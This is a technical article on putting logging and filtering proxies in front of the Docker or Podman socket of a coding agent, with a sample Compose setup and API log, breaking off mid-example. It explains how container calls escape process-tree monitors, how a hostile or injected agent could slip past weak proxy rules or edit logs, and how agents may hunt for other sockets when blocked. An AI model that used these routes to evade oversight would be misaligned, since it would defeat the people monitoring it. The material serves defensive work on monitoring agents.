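# Logging and filtering proxies on the Docker or Podman socket of a coding agent

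## How a coding agent's container commands reach the host

A socket proxy for Docker or Podman receives container commands in place of the background service that normally carries them out. It can log, change, forward or refuse them. Administrators first wanted such proxies for ordinary software, for instance to give a monitoring tool limited access to Docker. They are now also useful for coding agents, because an agent that works with containers makes many of its changes through the background service rather than through its own processes.

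A coding agent is a language model connected to tools such as a shell and a file editor. It works in a loop, observing its environment, choosing an action and executing it (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*). *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) equates the authority of such agents with that of a full user shell. The agent can run any command that the person who started it could run, including `docker`.

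### Containers, the daemon and the socket

A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, with its own view of files, network and other processes. It starts from an image, a read-only template that holds a program and the files it needs. Files that the container changes go into a writable layer on top of the image, which is deleted with the container. Data meant to outlast the container goes in a named volume or a bind mount. A named volume is storage that the container service manages. A bind mount makes a host directory or file available inside the container, so writing to it changes the host's own files.

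Docker splits its work between a client and a daemon. The daemon, `dockerd`, is a long-running service that creates, changes and deletes containers on request, and also manages images, networks and volumes. The `docker` command is a client that communicates with the daemon over HTTP, through an interface called the Engine API. On a single Linux machine, the requests normally pass through a socket, a special file (usually `/var/run/docker.sock`) that local programs open to exchange data with the daemon. Docker's overview lists Docker Compose, a tool for applications made of several containers, as another client of the same API. Any program that can open the socket and write HTTP to it can also act as a client.

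Podman is an alternative to Docker. Many of its commands don't need a socket, but it also offers an API service, a daemon that does the same job as `dockerd`. According to Podman's manual, the service's API has a compatibility layer that supports version 1.40 of Docker's API and a native layer named Libpod. The system-wide service listens at `/run/podman/podman.sock`, and each user can have a separate service with its socket under a personal directory such as `/run/user/1000`. The service usually starts when a client connects and exits after a few idle seconds, so an administrator may not find it running between calls.

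### The path of one command

Suppose an agent wants to run a project's tests in a clean Ubuntu container, with the project directory as a bind mount. It enters one `docker run` command in its shell. On a standard Docker installation, this happens:

1. The shell starts the `docker` client as a child process. The client looks up which daemon to contact and opens the socket.
2. The client translates the command line into API requests (several of them, even for one `docker run`) and writes them to the socket. The bind mount travels as text: a path on the host and a path inside the container.
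3. If the Ubuntu image is not on the machine, the daemon downloads it from a registry, a server that stores images.
4. The daemon creates the container, gives it a writable layer and connects it to a network. By default the container can reach external networks through the host's connection.
5. The daemon turns to containerd, a second service, which manages the life of containers. Docker's *Alternative container runtimes* names runc as the default program beneath containerd. As Docker explains in a comparison of the two services, containerd hands the container to runc through a small helper process, the shim, and monitors the container once it runs.
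6. Output from the tests flows back through the daemon to the client, which prints it in the agent's shell. When the main process ends, the container stops, but it stays on the machine until someone removes it.

The shell and the client run in the agent's own process tree. The work from the third step on happens in processes that were already running when the agent issued its command, or in their children. The agent gets text output as it would from any other command, so it's easy to forget that the work took place elsewhere.

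### What a trace of the agent's processes leaves out

Much of the recent work on monitoring agents follows the process tree. King and colleagues, for example, used `strace`, a Linux utility that logs system calls, the requests a program makes of the kernel. They ran each agent session in its own container, attached `strace` to the session's first process, and had it follow every process that the first one started, directly or indirectly. The logs from 30 sessions, run three at a time, held 8,240 events, none of which carried the tag of a neighbouring session.

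The log is that precise because it includes only the descendants of one root process, so it also leaves out any container that the daemon starts. For the `docker run` above, the trace would show the client starting, opening the socket, and sending and receiving data. A detailed enough trace might even preserve the text of the requests. It would not show the test program starting or writing files in the project directory, because those system calls come from a process that doesn't descend from the root process.

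Kernel-level enforcement has the same blind spot. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a monitor that uses eBPF, a Linux technology for attaching small programs to kernel events. Argus keeps a table of process numbers that starts with the agent's root process and its existing children, then adds each new process whose parent is already in the table. When a monitored event occurs, the eBPF program looks up the current process and exits immediately if its number is missing. A container's processes descend from the shim, so their numbers never enter the table. Kashyap and colleagues list the assumption that all of a task's actions stay within a single process tree as a limitation, and it is a serious one for agents that use Docker. They argue for Argus on the grounds that every effect of an agent crosses the system-call interface. A container's file write does cross that interface, but in a process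 that Argus ignores.

The host's audit log also doesn't show who made a change through a Docker container. Linux gives each process a login user ID, which child processes inherit and no process can change once it has been set. An audit log can therefore identify who took an action even after that person has switched to root. In *Podman: A more secure way to run containers*, Daniel Walsh of Red Hat (2018) compared this ID in Podman and Docker containers. A container that he started directly with Podman carried his own ID. A Docker container carried the value for "never set", because it descended from the Docker daemon, which descended from the system's first process. He then had a container from each tool modify the host's password file. The audit log recorded both changes, but only the Podman entry included his name. Walsh points out that if an attacker then deleted the Docker container,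 no trace would remain of who had made the change.

Walsh's result favours Podman only for commands that run directly. A container requested through Podman's socket descends from the API service, so a trace of the client's children misses it, as it would under Docker. In both cases, one record shows that a file changed, another shows that the client ran, and the API request connects the two.

### Why access to the socket amounts to root

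A normally installed Docker daemon is "rootful", meaning that it runs as root, the Linux account with unrestricted rights. Anyone who can write to the daemon's socket can use those rights. In the standard example from Docker's security documentation, a client starts a container in which the directory `/host` is the root directory of the host, and the container can then alter the host's filesystem without restriction. This requires no software flaw, since sharing host directories is an ordinary Docker feature. Docker concludes that only trusted users should control the daemon. By default, the daemon does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous requests. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes this default authorization model as "all or nothing".

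An agent usually gets this access without anyone deciding to grant it. On Linux, developers tend to add themselves to the `docker` group to avoid typing `sudo` before each command. Docker's post-installation guide warns that the group "grants root-level privileges", and that permanent membership opens the socket to every process in the login session. An agent started from a terminal in that session can therefore use the socket too. The guide also describes using a password-protected shell to keep other programs in the session off the socket, but adds that this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user.

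The other common route is to run the agent in a container and mount the socket inside it, which undoes most of the isolation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can build AI agents, avoids this because the mount would give the agent "root-equivalent control of the host", including every other container in the run. Instead, the agent writes a server program and a Dockerfile (the recipe for an image), and a service on the host builds and runs them. That service offers the agent four operations: a health check, submission, deployment and deployment status. When an agent needs only a few operations, all known in advance, a purpose-built service like this is probably safer than any proxy on the full API. It is harder to design one for a general coding agent, which may have to build, inspect, restart and debug containers in ways nobody listed beforehand.

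The risk extends to agents that nobody deliberately gave a socket. In July 2026, researchers at the firm Pillar Security reported a way around the sandboxes of several coding agents through a local Docker daemon, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

A rootless daemon limits the damage a container can do to the host. In Docker's *Rootless mode*, both the daemon and its containers run without root privileges inside a user namespace, a kernel feature that maps the user IDs inside it to different, unprivileged IDs outside. The daemon listens on a separate socket, such as `/run/user/1000/docker.sock`. A client can still ask for a container with the host's root directory mounted, but the container can change only what the unprivileged user could change.

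A rootless socket still gives access to whatever the user can reach, including source code, SSH keys and cloud credentials. But an agent that already runs as that user gains few new rights from the socket, so there is much less need to contain its container commands. They still need to be recorded, because rootless mode leaves the same gap in the process trace.

### Podman's warning, and what a proxy does

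Podman's manual warns that the API gives full access to everything Podman can do, and so allows a client to run arbitrary code as the user running the service, "with no ability to limit or audit this access". The only protection is the permission on the socket file. A later edition of the manual, Arch Linux's *podman-system-service*, adds an option to require a certificate from each client but keeps the warning, as does Ubuntu's copy for Podman 5.7.0. File permissions and certificates control who can connect, but they don't limit what a client can request afterwards.

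The word "audit" in that sentence is a little too strong. According to the same manual, Podman's default service files raise the logging level so that the service records some additional information about each API call. This logging can't stop a call, however, and none of the service's options (an idle timeout, certificates, and headers for web browsers) restricts which calls a client may make. Docker allows finer rules, which an administrator can set by adding an authorization plugin to the daemon.

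Because the API is ordinary HTTP and access to it depends on a file, an administrator can reserve the real socket for a proxy and give the agent a second socket on which the proxy listens. The client works as before, and the daemon needs no modification. The proxy can log each request and the daemon's response. It can also filter requests by comparing each one with a set of rules and forwarding those that fit, sometimes after altering them. It can deny a request that breaks the rules, so that the request never reaches the daemon.

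The security blogger raesene showed all three in 2021 with Caddy, a general-purpose web server, and a short configuration file. At first Caddy forwarded everything, and its debug log listed the method, path and response status of each request. The blogger used this log to compile an allowlist, so that the proxy would refuse any request not expressly permitted. Its seven entries allowed only reads: the daemon's version and general information, its events, the list of containers, a few statistics and a connection check. A client that tried to list images got an "EOF" error, as if the connection had dropped. The blogger called the setup a proof of concept, and one earlier version of Caddy had hung on some of Docker's responses, but the basic design needs nothing more elaborate.

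### Mistakes and hostile clients

People install these proxies for two purposes, and a setup that serves one can fail the other. The first is to reconstruct an agent's mistakes. An agent might delete a volume that it took for a leftover, or mount the wrong directory and overwrite its contents, and someone then has to find out what happened and whether they can undo it. Such an agent isn't trying to hide anything. The log has to be complete and detailed enough to work from, and a filtering rule that lets too much through does little harm to the record.

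The second purpose is to contain a hostile client. An agent can become one through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a source file or an issue report, and the model follows them as if they were part of its task. Kashyap and colleagues tested four models, since superseded, on 126 attack scenarios, nearly all of them indirect prompt injections. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Without a defence, the success rate ranged from 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.3% for GPT-5.1. In their threat model, the attacker can run any code with the agent's privileges and knows the defence's rules.

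An opponent like that can get past a proxy through a single weak rule. Raesene argued for listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, because otherwise "one missing path could ruin your whole day". If the daemon runs as root, one permitted request that mounts the host's root directory is enough to give an attacker root on the host. The attacker can then also rewrite a log kept there, which undermines the proxy's first purpose.

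King and colleagues similarly rely on the containers in their experiment for attribution, or knowing which session a system call belongs to, but expressly not for containment. A proxy that faithfully logs and forwards every request can likewise be relied on for attribution but not for containment.

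## Choosing a daemon for the agent and placing the proxy in front of it

The daemon behind a socket proxy determines how much the proxy has to prevent. The existing daemon on a developer's machine is the easiest one to give an agent, but it also manages everyone else's containers. An administrator can instead set up a second, rootless daemon, put a private daemon in a small virtual machine, or withhold the API and have a service build and run containers for the agent.

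| Arrangement | What the agent can damage | What the record covers | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's daemon behind a proxy | Any container, image or volume that the rules leave open; through a weak rule, the whole host | Every call through the proxy | High: each change needs its own repair |
| Rootless daemon under its own account | That account's files, containers and volumes | Nothing, unless a proxy stands in front | Moderate: wipe the daemon's data and download images again |
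| Private daemon in a virtual machine | The virtual machine, plus any directory shared with write access | Blocked network traffic, but not container calls | Low inside the machine; shared files need their own repair |
| Narrow build-and-run service | Its own source directory, plus whatever its program can reach over the network | Each submission and deployment | Low, if the service keeps earlier versions |

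### The host's daemon

An agent needs the host's daemon when it has to work with existing containers on the host, for instance to read a database's logs or restart a broken web server. If that daemon runs as root, only the proxy's rules keep the agent from gaining root on the host. Even a well-meaning agent can harm other people's work, for example by running `docker volume prune --all`, which deletes unused volumes from every project on the machine. The administrator can't reset the daemon afterwards without destroying things unrelated to the agent.

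According to Docker's security announcements, a malicious container in Docker Desktop before version 4.44.3 (August 2025) could reach the daemon and launch more containers without a mounted socket. Those calls would have bypassed any proxy, so it could not have logged them.

### A rootless daemon under its own account

A rootless daemon can access whatever its user can, so it should not run under the developer's account. Here it runs under a dedicated account, `agentd`, which has nothing valuable in its home directory.

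The separate account also keeps the agent away from the real socket. The daemon's socket is in `agentd`'s runtime directory, which, according to Docker, only that user should be able to enter. An agent under any other account therefore has to go through the proxy, while one that runs as `agentd` can open the socket directly and bypass the proxy.

The daemon stores all its images, containers and named volumes in one directory, `~/.local/share/docker`. An administrator can stop the daemon, delete that directory and start again without affecting anyone else's containers. The agent loses its volumes and has to download its images again. Deleting the directory doesn't undo changes that a container made to host files through a bind mount.

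Rootless containers can cause file permission problems. Root inside the container maps to `agentd` on the host, but any other user maps to a high-numbered ID that normally lacks permission to change the project's files. A database image that runs as its own user may therefore fail to write to a bind mount.

### A private daemon in a virtual machine

Docker Sandboxes is Docker's product for running coding agents in isolation. An early version used ordinary containers and offered a `--mount-docker-socket` option. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that this option gave the agent full access to the host's daemon. In January, Docker (2026) announced a version based on microVMs, light virtual machines that each have their own Linux kernel.

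Each microVM holds the agent and a complete Docker daemon. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent has no path to the host's daemon. The exception is local MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools. They run on the host, and any container they start uses the host's Docker.

The agent can destroy everything inside the virtual machine. Its access to the host depends mainly on how it receives the project. By default, the `sbx run` command shares the current directory with write access, so the agent's edits reach the host immediately. The agent can edit Git hooks, which are scripts that run on the host when the developer next commits, and `git diff` does not show these changes. If a project file is a hard link (a second name for a file that also exists elsewhere), editing it also changes the file in the other location.

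In clone mode, the sandbox receives the repository read-only. The agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches the agent's commits. The agent can still read everything in the repository's directory, including secrets in files that Git doesn't track. Reehals (2026) writes in *Docker Sandboxes* that users have to choose this mode when they create the sandbox, and that it doesn't work from a Git worktree, an extra working directory attached to a repository.

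Clone mode also helps when the sharing mechanism has a bug. In September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws that let a malicious guest use symbolic links to escape the shared workspace. Docker advised anyone who couldn't update to use clone mode and add no writable mounts, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a separate flaw in Docker Sandboxes, fixed in version 0.55.0 in November 2026, that let an update to a previously approved agent kit send a developer's API keys to an attacker.

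The weak point of this arrangement is logging. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* directs users to `sbx policy log`, which lists blocked network requests and the reasons for blocking them. The agent's calls to its private daemon never cross that network boundary, so the log omits them. An administrator could install a socket proxy inside the microVM to help reconstruct an honest agent's mistakes. The proxy would not restrain a hostile agent, which has `sudo` there and could open the real socket or edit the proxy's log.

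Undoing is easy by comparison, because the command `sbx rm` deletes the virtual machine with all its containers, images and volumes, along with any commits in the private copy that the developer has not fetched. According to a post on Docker's blog, the command also deletes the image cache, and sandboxes do not share image layers, so every new sandbox downloads its own. The author calls this wasteful but worth it. Changes in a directory shared with write access survive the deletion.

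### A service instead of a daemon

*AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) gives its agent four routes to a host-side service instead of a socket. The agent puts its code in a directory shared with the host and asks for a deployment. The service then builds the image, starts the container, checks that the program responds, and sends the agent the program's address. If something is wrong, such as an incompatible interface, the agent gets an error message it can act on.

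The resulting container has no bind mounts and receives only environment variables, which hold credentials for a language model, the task's settings and a port number. The agent has no field for naming a host directory, so no rule is needed to check one. This is an advantage over the Engine API, where a single request to create a container can contain dozens of settings.

The agent still decides what code runs. The daemon executes the build steps in the agent's Dockerfile, and the finished program can use the model credentials and change data in any service it can reach. *AppSci-Bench* limits the consequences by tearing down the whole task environment after the build phase and starting a new one from prepared data. Outside a benchmark, the service would need to keep a copy of each submission so that someone could redeploy an earlier one.

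For a general coding agent that needs more than such a service offers, a rootless daemon under its own account, with a proxy in front, is probably the best compromise, because it limits the damage and leaves a record. A virtual machine contains a hostile agent better. Someone who needs both stronger containment and a record can put the daemon in a separate virtual machine and keep the agent and the proxy outside it, though this takes more setup.

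### Where each part goes

The same placement works for a rootful or a rootless daemon:

1. **Separate the accounts.** The proxy runs under an account that can open the real socket. The agent runs under another one, with no `sudo` rights and no membership of the `docker` group. In front of a rootful daemon, the proxy's account is itself equivalent to root, so the agent must not be able to change the proxy's program or configuration.
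2. **Reserve the real socket for the proxy.** Remove the agent's account from the `docker` group and end its open sessions, which keep their old membership. If the agent runs in a container, leave the real socket out of its mounts. Other leftover routes to the daemon need a separate check.
3. **Open a new endpoint.** This is a second Unix socket or a port on a private network, and the proxy listens on it.
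4. **Set `DOCKER_HOST`.** This environment variable tells the client which daemon to contact, for example `unix:///run/agent-proxy/s42.sock` or `tcp://proxy:2375`.
5. **Put the log out of the agent's reach.** It should not be in the project directory or in any other directory that the agent can write to, whether directly or through a bind mount.

The agent can change or unset `DOCKER_HOST`, so the variable is only a convenience, and the protection comes from the second step. Since version 23, Docker's client connects to an available rootless daemon by default, and rootlesscontaine.rs recommends confirming this with `docker info`, which prints the context in use.

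If the proxy runs as a container on the same daemon that it guards, the agent can see it in the list of containers and, unless a rule forbids this, stop or delete it. Docker's default logging deletes a container's output along with the container, so one command would remove both the proxy and its log. Running the proxy as an ordinary host service or on a different daemon avoids this. Otherwise, the proxy should send each log entry to the system journal or to another machine as it occurs.

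### Why a read-only socket mount does not help

Mounting `/var/run/docker.sock` into a container with the read-only suffix `:ro` does not limit the container to reading from the API, though many configuration files include the suffix, apparently for that purpose. The blogger amf3 calls this "little more than security theater", and shows that the behaviour is not specific to Docker by reproducing it with a socket created in Python.

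A client can send the daemon the same requests through a read-only socket mount as through a writable one, including a request to delete a volume. A read-only mount prevents changes to files, such as writing to their contents or altering their permissions. But a socket file has no contents, and the client uses it only to find the daemon. Once the two have connected, their data passes through the kernel without touching the file. For this reason, the compliance rule in Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* also fails a container with a read-only socket mount.

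The suffix does no harm on the proxy's own mount, where it often appears. But the filtering comes entirely from the proxy's rules.

### Unix socket or TCP port

A Unix socket has an owner, a group and permissions, which the kernel uses to control who may connect. The kernel can also give the proxy the client's user ID and process ID. A TCP port has no owner or permissions, so any process that can reach it can use it unless the proxy does its own check. Podman's manual strongly advises against offering the API over a network and warns that even a port on localhost is open to anyone with access to the system.

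Ecosyste.ms' *wollomatic/socket-proxy* reproduces the documentation of wollomatic's open-source proxy. It creates its filtered Unix socket with mode 0600, which lets in only the proxy's own account. To let a group connect too, the administrator has to change the mode to 0660 and choose the right group. A new socket normally takes the main group of the process that created it, which is `docker` in the documentation's Docker Compose example. An agent that joined this group to reach the filtered socket could also open the real one. The proxy should instead have a new group, shared with the agent, as its main group and `docker` as an additional one.

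TCP is common when the agent and proxy run in separate containers, because they can share a network without sharing files. No other containers should be on that network. In Docker Compose, the setting `internal: true` also cuts the network off from the outside. Wollomatic's proxy accepts connections only from its own machine until an administrator lists other clients by address or container name. It can also apply different rules to different containers, but only over TCP.

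On a single machine, the Unix socket is the safer default. TCP is acceptable on a private network if the proxy also checks the client's address.

### One endpoint for each session

An ordinary Engine API request has no field for the agent session that sent it. If two sessions share an endpoint, the log may not show which agent deleted a volume. Each session should therefore have its own socket or port, and each log entry should include the session's name. The simplest way to do this is to run one proxy process per session. A shared TCP proxy can tell sessions apart by source address, but Docker reuses container addresses, so the administrator also needs a record of which session had each address and when.

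A session's proxy socket should close when the session ends. *AppSci-Bench* halts the agent's container before it starts the evaluation environment, which has the same network address as the environment the agent worked with. Otherwise, a background process left over from the build could reach the new environment. A leftover process could use a reused proxy socket in the same way, and its requests would then be logged under the wrong session.

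### Podman's socket activation

Podman's on-demand API service depends on systemd, which listens on the socket and starts `podman system service` when a call arrives and the service isn't already running. By default, the service exits after five seconds without activity. The `--time` option or a line in `containers.conf` changes this limit, and a value of 0 removes it.

Under systemd, the Podman service exits after an idle timeout and starts again when a client connects to the socket. A proxy in front of it should therefore open a new connection when a client calls rather than rely on an old idle one. A health check should test whether the socket answers, because it is normal for no Podman process to be running. Each check starts the service if it has stopped, so checking every few seconds keeps it running permanently. If an administrator starts the service by hand without systemd, nothing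 restarts it after the timeout, so the timeout should be set to 0, which disables it.

`podman system service` supports only one listening socket, so it can't provide a private socket for each agent, or one for the proxy and another for everyone else. The proxy has to create the session sockets itself and pass all their traffic to Podman's socket. If rootless Podman runs under an account such as `agentd` with user ID 1500, that socket is `/run/user/1500/podman/podman.sock`. `loginctl enable-linger agentd` lets the account's services run while nobody is logged in.

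The manual's instructions for access from inside a container are to mount the socket and start the container with `--security-opt label=disable`. This option turns off the separation that SELinux, a Linux access-control system, normally enforces between the container and the host. Running the proxy as an ordinary host process avoids the need for a proxy container without that protection.

### When the proxy stops

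If the proxy stops, new calls fail immediately. The Docker client reports that it cannot connect to the Docker daemon, even though the daemon is still working. Running containers continue because they don't depend on the proxy, but interactive shells and log streams that pass through it disconnect.

If a call is interrupted, the log may not show whether it took effect. For example, the daemon may have deleted a volume just before the proxy could log the response. The proxy should therefore log each request before forwarding it, so that there is at least a record of the request.

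If the proxy is down, a coding agent will probably treat the connection error as a problem to solve. It may try to start Docker, look for other sockets or unset `DOCKER_HOST`, which makes the client try its default daemon. None of this will reach the real daemon if the agent's account cannot open its socket. The setup then "fails closed", meaning that a breakdown blocks calls instead of letting them through unchecked. A start-up script that switches to the real socket when the proxy is missing would undo this.

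A proxy can also fail open while it is running. Docker Desktop has a feature that restricts which commands a container may send through a mounted socket. Version 4.46.0 ignored this feature's configuration, and Docker fixed the bug in version 4.47.0 in September 2025. An administrator who had set the restrictions correctly but never tested them would not have noticed. Sending a call that the proxy should refuse is a useful test after each update.

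Wollomatic's proxy fails closed in most respects. It exits if a rule contains an invalid pattern, and it refuses every HTTP method for which it has no rule. However, it doesn't restrict bind mounts by default, so a client may mount any host directory unless the administrator sets a limit.

If a full disk prevents the proxy from writing a log entry, the proxy should also refuse mutating calls until it can write again. The agent loses some working time, but an unrecorded deletion may be impossible to explain later.

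Restarting the daemon can break the proxy's connection, because the daemon may create a new socket file while the proxy's container still has the old one mounted. Wollomatic's proxy has a watchdog that tests the socket at a chosen interval and can stop the proxy when the test fails, so that Docker restarts it. The documentation's example tests once an hour, which could leave an agent without containers for most of that hour. Mounting the directory that holds the socket, instead of the socket file, usually avoids the problem. The same applies to the agent's container when it reaches the proxy through a Unix socket.

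### A complete configuration

In an example setup that combines these choices on one Linux machine, the agent and the proxy run in separate containers on the host's ordinary daemon. The proxy forwards calls to a second, rootless daemon, which runs under the account `agentd` and is the only daemon the agent can use. The agent therefore cannot see or delete the proxy, which runs on the ordinary daemon.

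An administrator first creates the account and a workspace for a session named `s42`:

```
sudo useradd --create-home --uid 1500 agentd
sudo loginctl enable-linger agentd
# then, logged in as agentd:
dockerd-rootless-setuptool.sh install
# then, as the administrator again:
sudo install -d -o 1501 -g 1501 /srv/agent/s42
sudo setfacl -m u:1500:rwX,d:u:1500:rwX,d:u:1501:rwX /srv/agent/s42
```

The agent will run with user ID 1501. The last command gives both IDs access to new files in the workspace, so that the agent and the containers it starts can work on the same project. The administrator then saves this Compose file where the agent can't reach it:

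```yaml
services:
  proxy:
    image: wollomatic/socket-proxy:1
    user: "1500:1500"
    restart: on-failure
    read_only: true
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: [no-new-privileges]
    command:
      - '-socketpath=/run/real/docker.sock'
      - '-listenip=0.0.0.0'
      - '-allowfrom=agent'
      - '-loglevel=debug'
      - '-logjson'
      - '-allowHEAD=.*'
      - '-allowGET=.*'
      - '-allowPOST=.*'
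      - '-allowPUT=.*'
      - '-allowDELETE=.*'
      - '-allowbindmountfrom=/srv/agent/${SESSION}'
    volumes:
      - /run/user/1500:/run/real:ro
    networks: [control]
    logging:
      driver: journald
      options:
        tag: "docker-proxy-${SESSION}"

  agent:
    image: example/coding-agent   # must include the docker client
    user: "1501:1501"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: [no-new-privileges]
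    working_dir: /srv/agent/${SESSION}
    environment:
      DOCKER_HOST: tcp://proxy:2375
    extra_hosts:
      - "host.docker.internal:host-gateway"
    volumes:
      - /srv/agent/${SESSION}:/srv/agent/${SESSION}
    networks: [control, outside]
    depends_on: [proxy]

networks:
  control:
    internal: true
  outside: {}
```

The command `SESSION=s42 docker compose -p s42 up -d` starts the pair. The `-p` option gives each session its own project, and so its own proxy and `control` network. The agent also joins the `outside` network to reach its language model.

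When the agent runs its tests in a container with the workspace as a bind mount, its client sends the requests to port 2375 of the proxy. The proxy checks that they come from the agent's container and that the bind mount lies within the workspace. It writes them to its log, which goes to the host's journal under the session's tag, and passes them to the socket in `/run/real`. The rootless daemon then starts the test container with the rights of `agentd`. Afterwards the administrator can read the session's calls with `journalctl CONTAINER_TAG=docker-proxy-s42`.

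The workspace needs the same path inside and outside the agent's container because the daemon looks up bind-mount paths on the host. If the agent saw its project at `/work` and asked for a mount of `/work`, the daemon would look for `/work` on the host. A web server that the agent starts with a published port also listens on the host, so the agent reaches it at `host.docker.internal`, not `localhost`.

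This configuration records almost everything but forbids little, so it suits an agent that makes honest mistakes. A hostile agent could try to get around the bind-mount limit, which doesn't cover other kinds of mount, to reach `agentd`'s files, including the real socket. If it succeeded, the damage would be limited to that account unless the agent also found a flaw in the kernel or in Docker, but the log would no longer be complete. Guarding against a hostile agent would require replacing the `.*` patterns, which match every path, with stricter rules.

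To use Podman, the administrator enables the `podman.socket` service for `agentd` and changes the first option to `-socketpath=/run/real/podman/podman.sock`.

### Existing set-ups for coding agents

Several developers have published similar arrangements. hrubymar10's *claude-docker* runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in a container that reaches wollomatic's proxy over TCP, and the proxy forwards permitted calls to the host's daemon. The project mirrors host paths, as in the example above, and derives the permitted bind mounts from the directories the user has mounted for the agent. `docker compose up` and `docker compose exec` therefore work on the developer's existing containers without extra configuration.

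The project's stated purpose is "a safety net for bad prompts, not bad actors". hrubymar10 rules out any hardening that would block a legitimate way of working, even if it closed a theoretical attack path, and advises anyone who fears a deliberately hostile agent not to give it the Docker socket. That is a sensible limit for a design that uses the host's daemon. However, the wrapper that blocks `docker` commands such as `run`, `build` and `cp` is weaker than it may look, because it works on the client's side. A program that sends HTTP directly to the proxy bypasses the wrapper and is subject only to the proxy's own rules.

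The design's commands also open each new Claude Code session inside the same running container, so two sessions reach the proxy from the same address. *Claude Code Docker*, a separate project with a similar name, avoids this by creating a container for each session. It also sends Docker calls through a proxy with an allowlist.

*Docker Socket Proxy and Sibling Containers*, from daaain's devcontainer-security guide, is much stricter. It covers dev containers, in which the editor VS Code can run a whole development environment. It uses another open-source proxy, from the company Tecnativa, and turns off all POST requests, which in effect makes the proxy read-only. The agent can list containers, read their logs and inspect them, but it can't create containers, build images or run commands in a container. If the agent needs to trigger something in another container, such as a database backup,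 the guide recommends giving that container an HTTP endpoint for the purpose.

With so few changes possible, there is little to undo, but read access can still expose secrets. Inspecting a container reveals its environment variables, which in the guide's own example include the database password.

The guide's network layout could also put an agent's calls in the wrong log. For teams that work on several copies of a project at once, the guide puts every copy's agent and proxy on one network with the database. Every proxy there is named `docker-proxy`, and Docker's name service can return the address of any container with that name, so an agent's call may go through another copy's proxy and be logged there. Giving each agent and its proxy a separate private network would prevent this, and the agents could still share a second network with the database.

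## What to record for each API call

Most `docker` commands map directly to one endpoint of the Engine API. Docker names running a container as the notable exception.

### The requests behind `docker run`

Suppose an agent runs its tests with this command:

```
docker run --name tests -e CI=1 -e DB_PASSWORD \
  -v /srv/agent/s42:/work -w /work ubuntu:24.04 ./run-tests.sh
```

If the Ubuntu image isn't on the machine yet, the proxy receives about seven requests. This illustrative log shortens the container's ID and leaves out the request bodies:

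```
09:14:02.101 HEAD /_ping                                             200
09:14:02.109 POST /v1.54/containers/create?name=tests                404 no such image
09:14:02.115 POST /v1.54/images/create?fromImage=ubuntu&tag=24.04    200
09:14:06.480 POST /v1.54/containers/create?name=tests                201 Id=7c1e9b04
09:14:06.522 POST /v1.54/containers/7c1e9b04/attach?stderr=1&stdout=1&stream=1  101
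09:14:06.527 POST /v1.54/containers/7c1e9b04/wait?condition=next-exit  200 exit code 0 (09:14:31)
09:14:06.530 POST /v1.54/containers/7c1e9b04/start                   204
```

The first request is a version check. The client uses it to find the highest API version that both it and the daemon support, then puts that version at the start of every later path. The version here is 1.54, while Docker (2026) raised the current version to 1.57 with Engine 29.10.0 in November. Docker's *Engine API version history* recommends that clients try HEAD for the check and fall back to GET, so a proxy that refuses HEAD will probably receive an extra GET.

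The client then tries to create the container. The daemon returns 404 because the image is missing, so the client asks it to pull the image through `/images/create`, an endpoint whose name is easy to misread as building an image. After the pull, the client repeats its request to create the container, and the daemon returns the new container's ID. If the image had already been on the machine, the first attempt would have succeeded and the log would have five lines.

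Docker's client code calls `attach` and `wait` before `start` so that the client doesn't miss the first output or the exit of a very short-lived container. The `attach` connection is upgraded to carry the output. The daemon answers the `wait` request with status 200 at once, but sends the exit code only when the container stops. A proxy that writes one line per finished request would list both calls after `start`, in the wrong order, so it should record when each call began as well as when it ended.

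With `docker run -d`, which leaves the container running in the background, the client doesn't send an attach request. It still sends the wait request, but quits without waiting for the response. The log then contains no exit code unless another call returns it.

A status code of 200 doesn't prove that a pull, push or build worked. The daemon sends the code when it begins to report progress, and a later failure appears only as an error message in the response. The proxy should therefore keep at least the last part of these responses.

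### Why paths are not enough

The path and status logged for the successful create request show that a container called `tests` was created, but they don't give enough detail to recreate it. Its other settings, including the image, command, environment variables, mounts, networks and privileges, are in the request body. The log line would therefore look the same if the agent had mounted the host's root directory or run a different program.

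A log of request paths omits just as much about other calls. `docker exec`, which runs a command in an existing container, sends one request to create an "exec instance" and another to start it. The command is in the body of the first request, so `ls` and `rm -rf /work` look the same in that log. For a call to `/containers/prune`, only the daemon's response lists the IDs of the deleted containers.

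The query string matters too. `DELETE /containers/tests` leaves the container's anonymous volumes (those the user didn't name) in place, and adding `?v=1` deletes them. A logger that cuts off paths at the question mark would record both calls identically.

Even the version prefix can change what a request does. According to Docker's *Engine API version history*, a read-only bind mount in version 1.44 and later also makes filesystems mounted beneath it read-only, if the kernel and runtime support this. Under older versions, such as `/v1.43`, the same request body leaves those filesystems writable.

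The proxy can also inspect each container immediately after the daemon creates it and save the response, because the request body doesn't fully describe the container. The daemon ignores properties it doesn't recognise and fills in missing ones from the image and its own configuration. The `VolumesFrom` setting copies another container's mounts, but the request identifies that container only by name or ID.

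### A record that supports reconstruction

Because the proxy logs each request before forwarding it and can't edit an append-only log afterwards, each call needs two entries with a shared call number. For the successful create request, they might look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 2083, "call": 1042, "event": "request",
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:06.480Z",
  "session": "s42",
  "tool_call": "call_0187",
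  "method": "POST",
  "path": "/v1.54/containers/create?name=tests",
  "body": {
    "Image": "ubuntu:24.04",
    "Cmd": ["./run-tests.sh"],
    "WorkingDir": "/work",
    "Env": ["CI=1", "DB_PASSWORD=REDACTED-5e1f"],
    "HostConfig": {"Binds": ["/srv/agent/s42:/work"]}
  },
  "decision": "forward",
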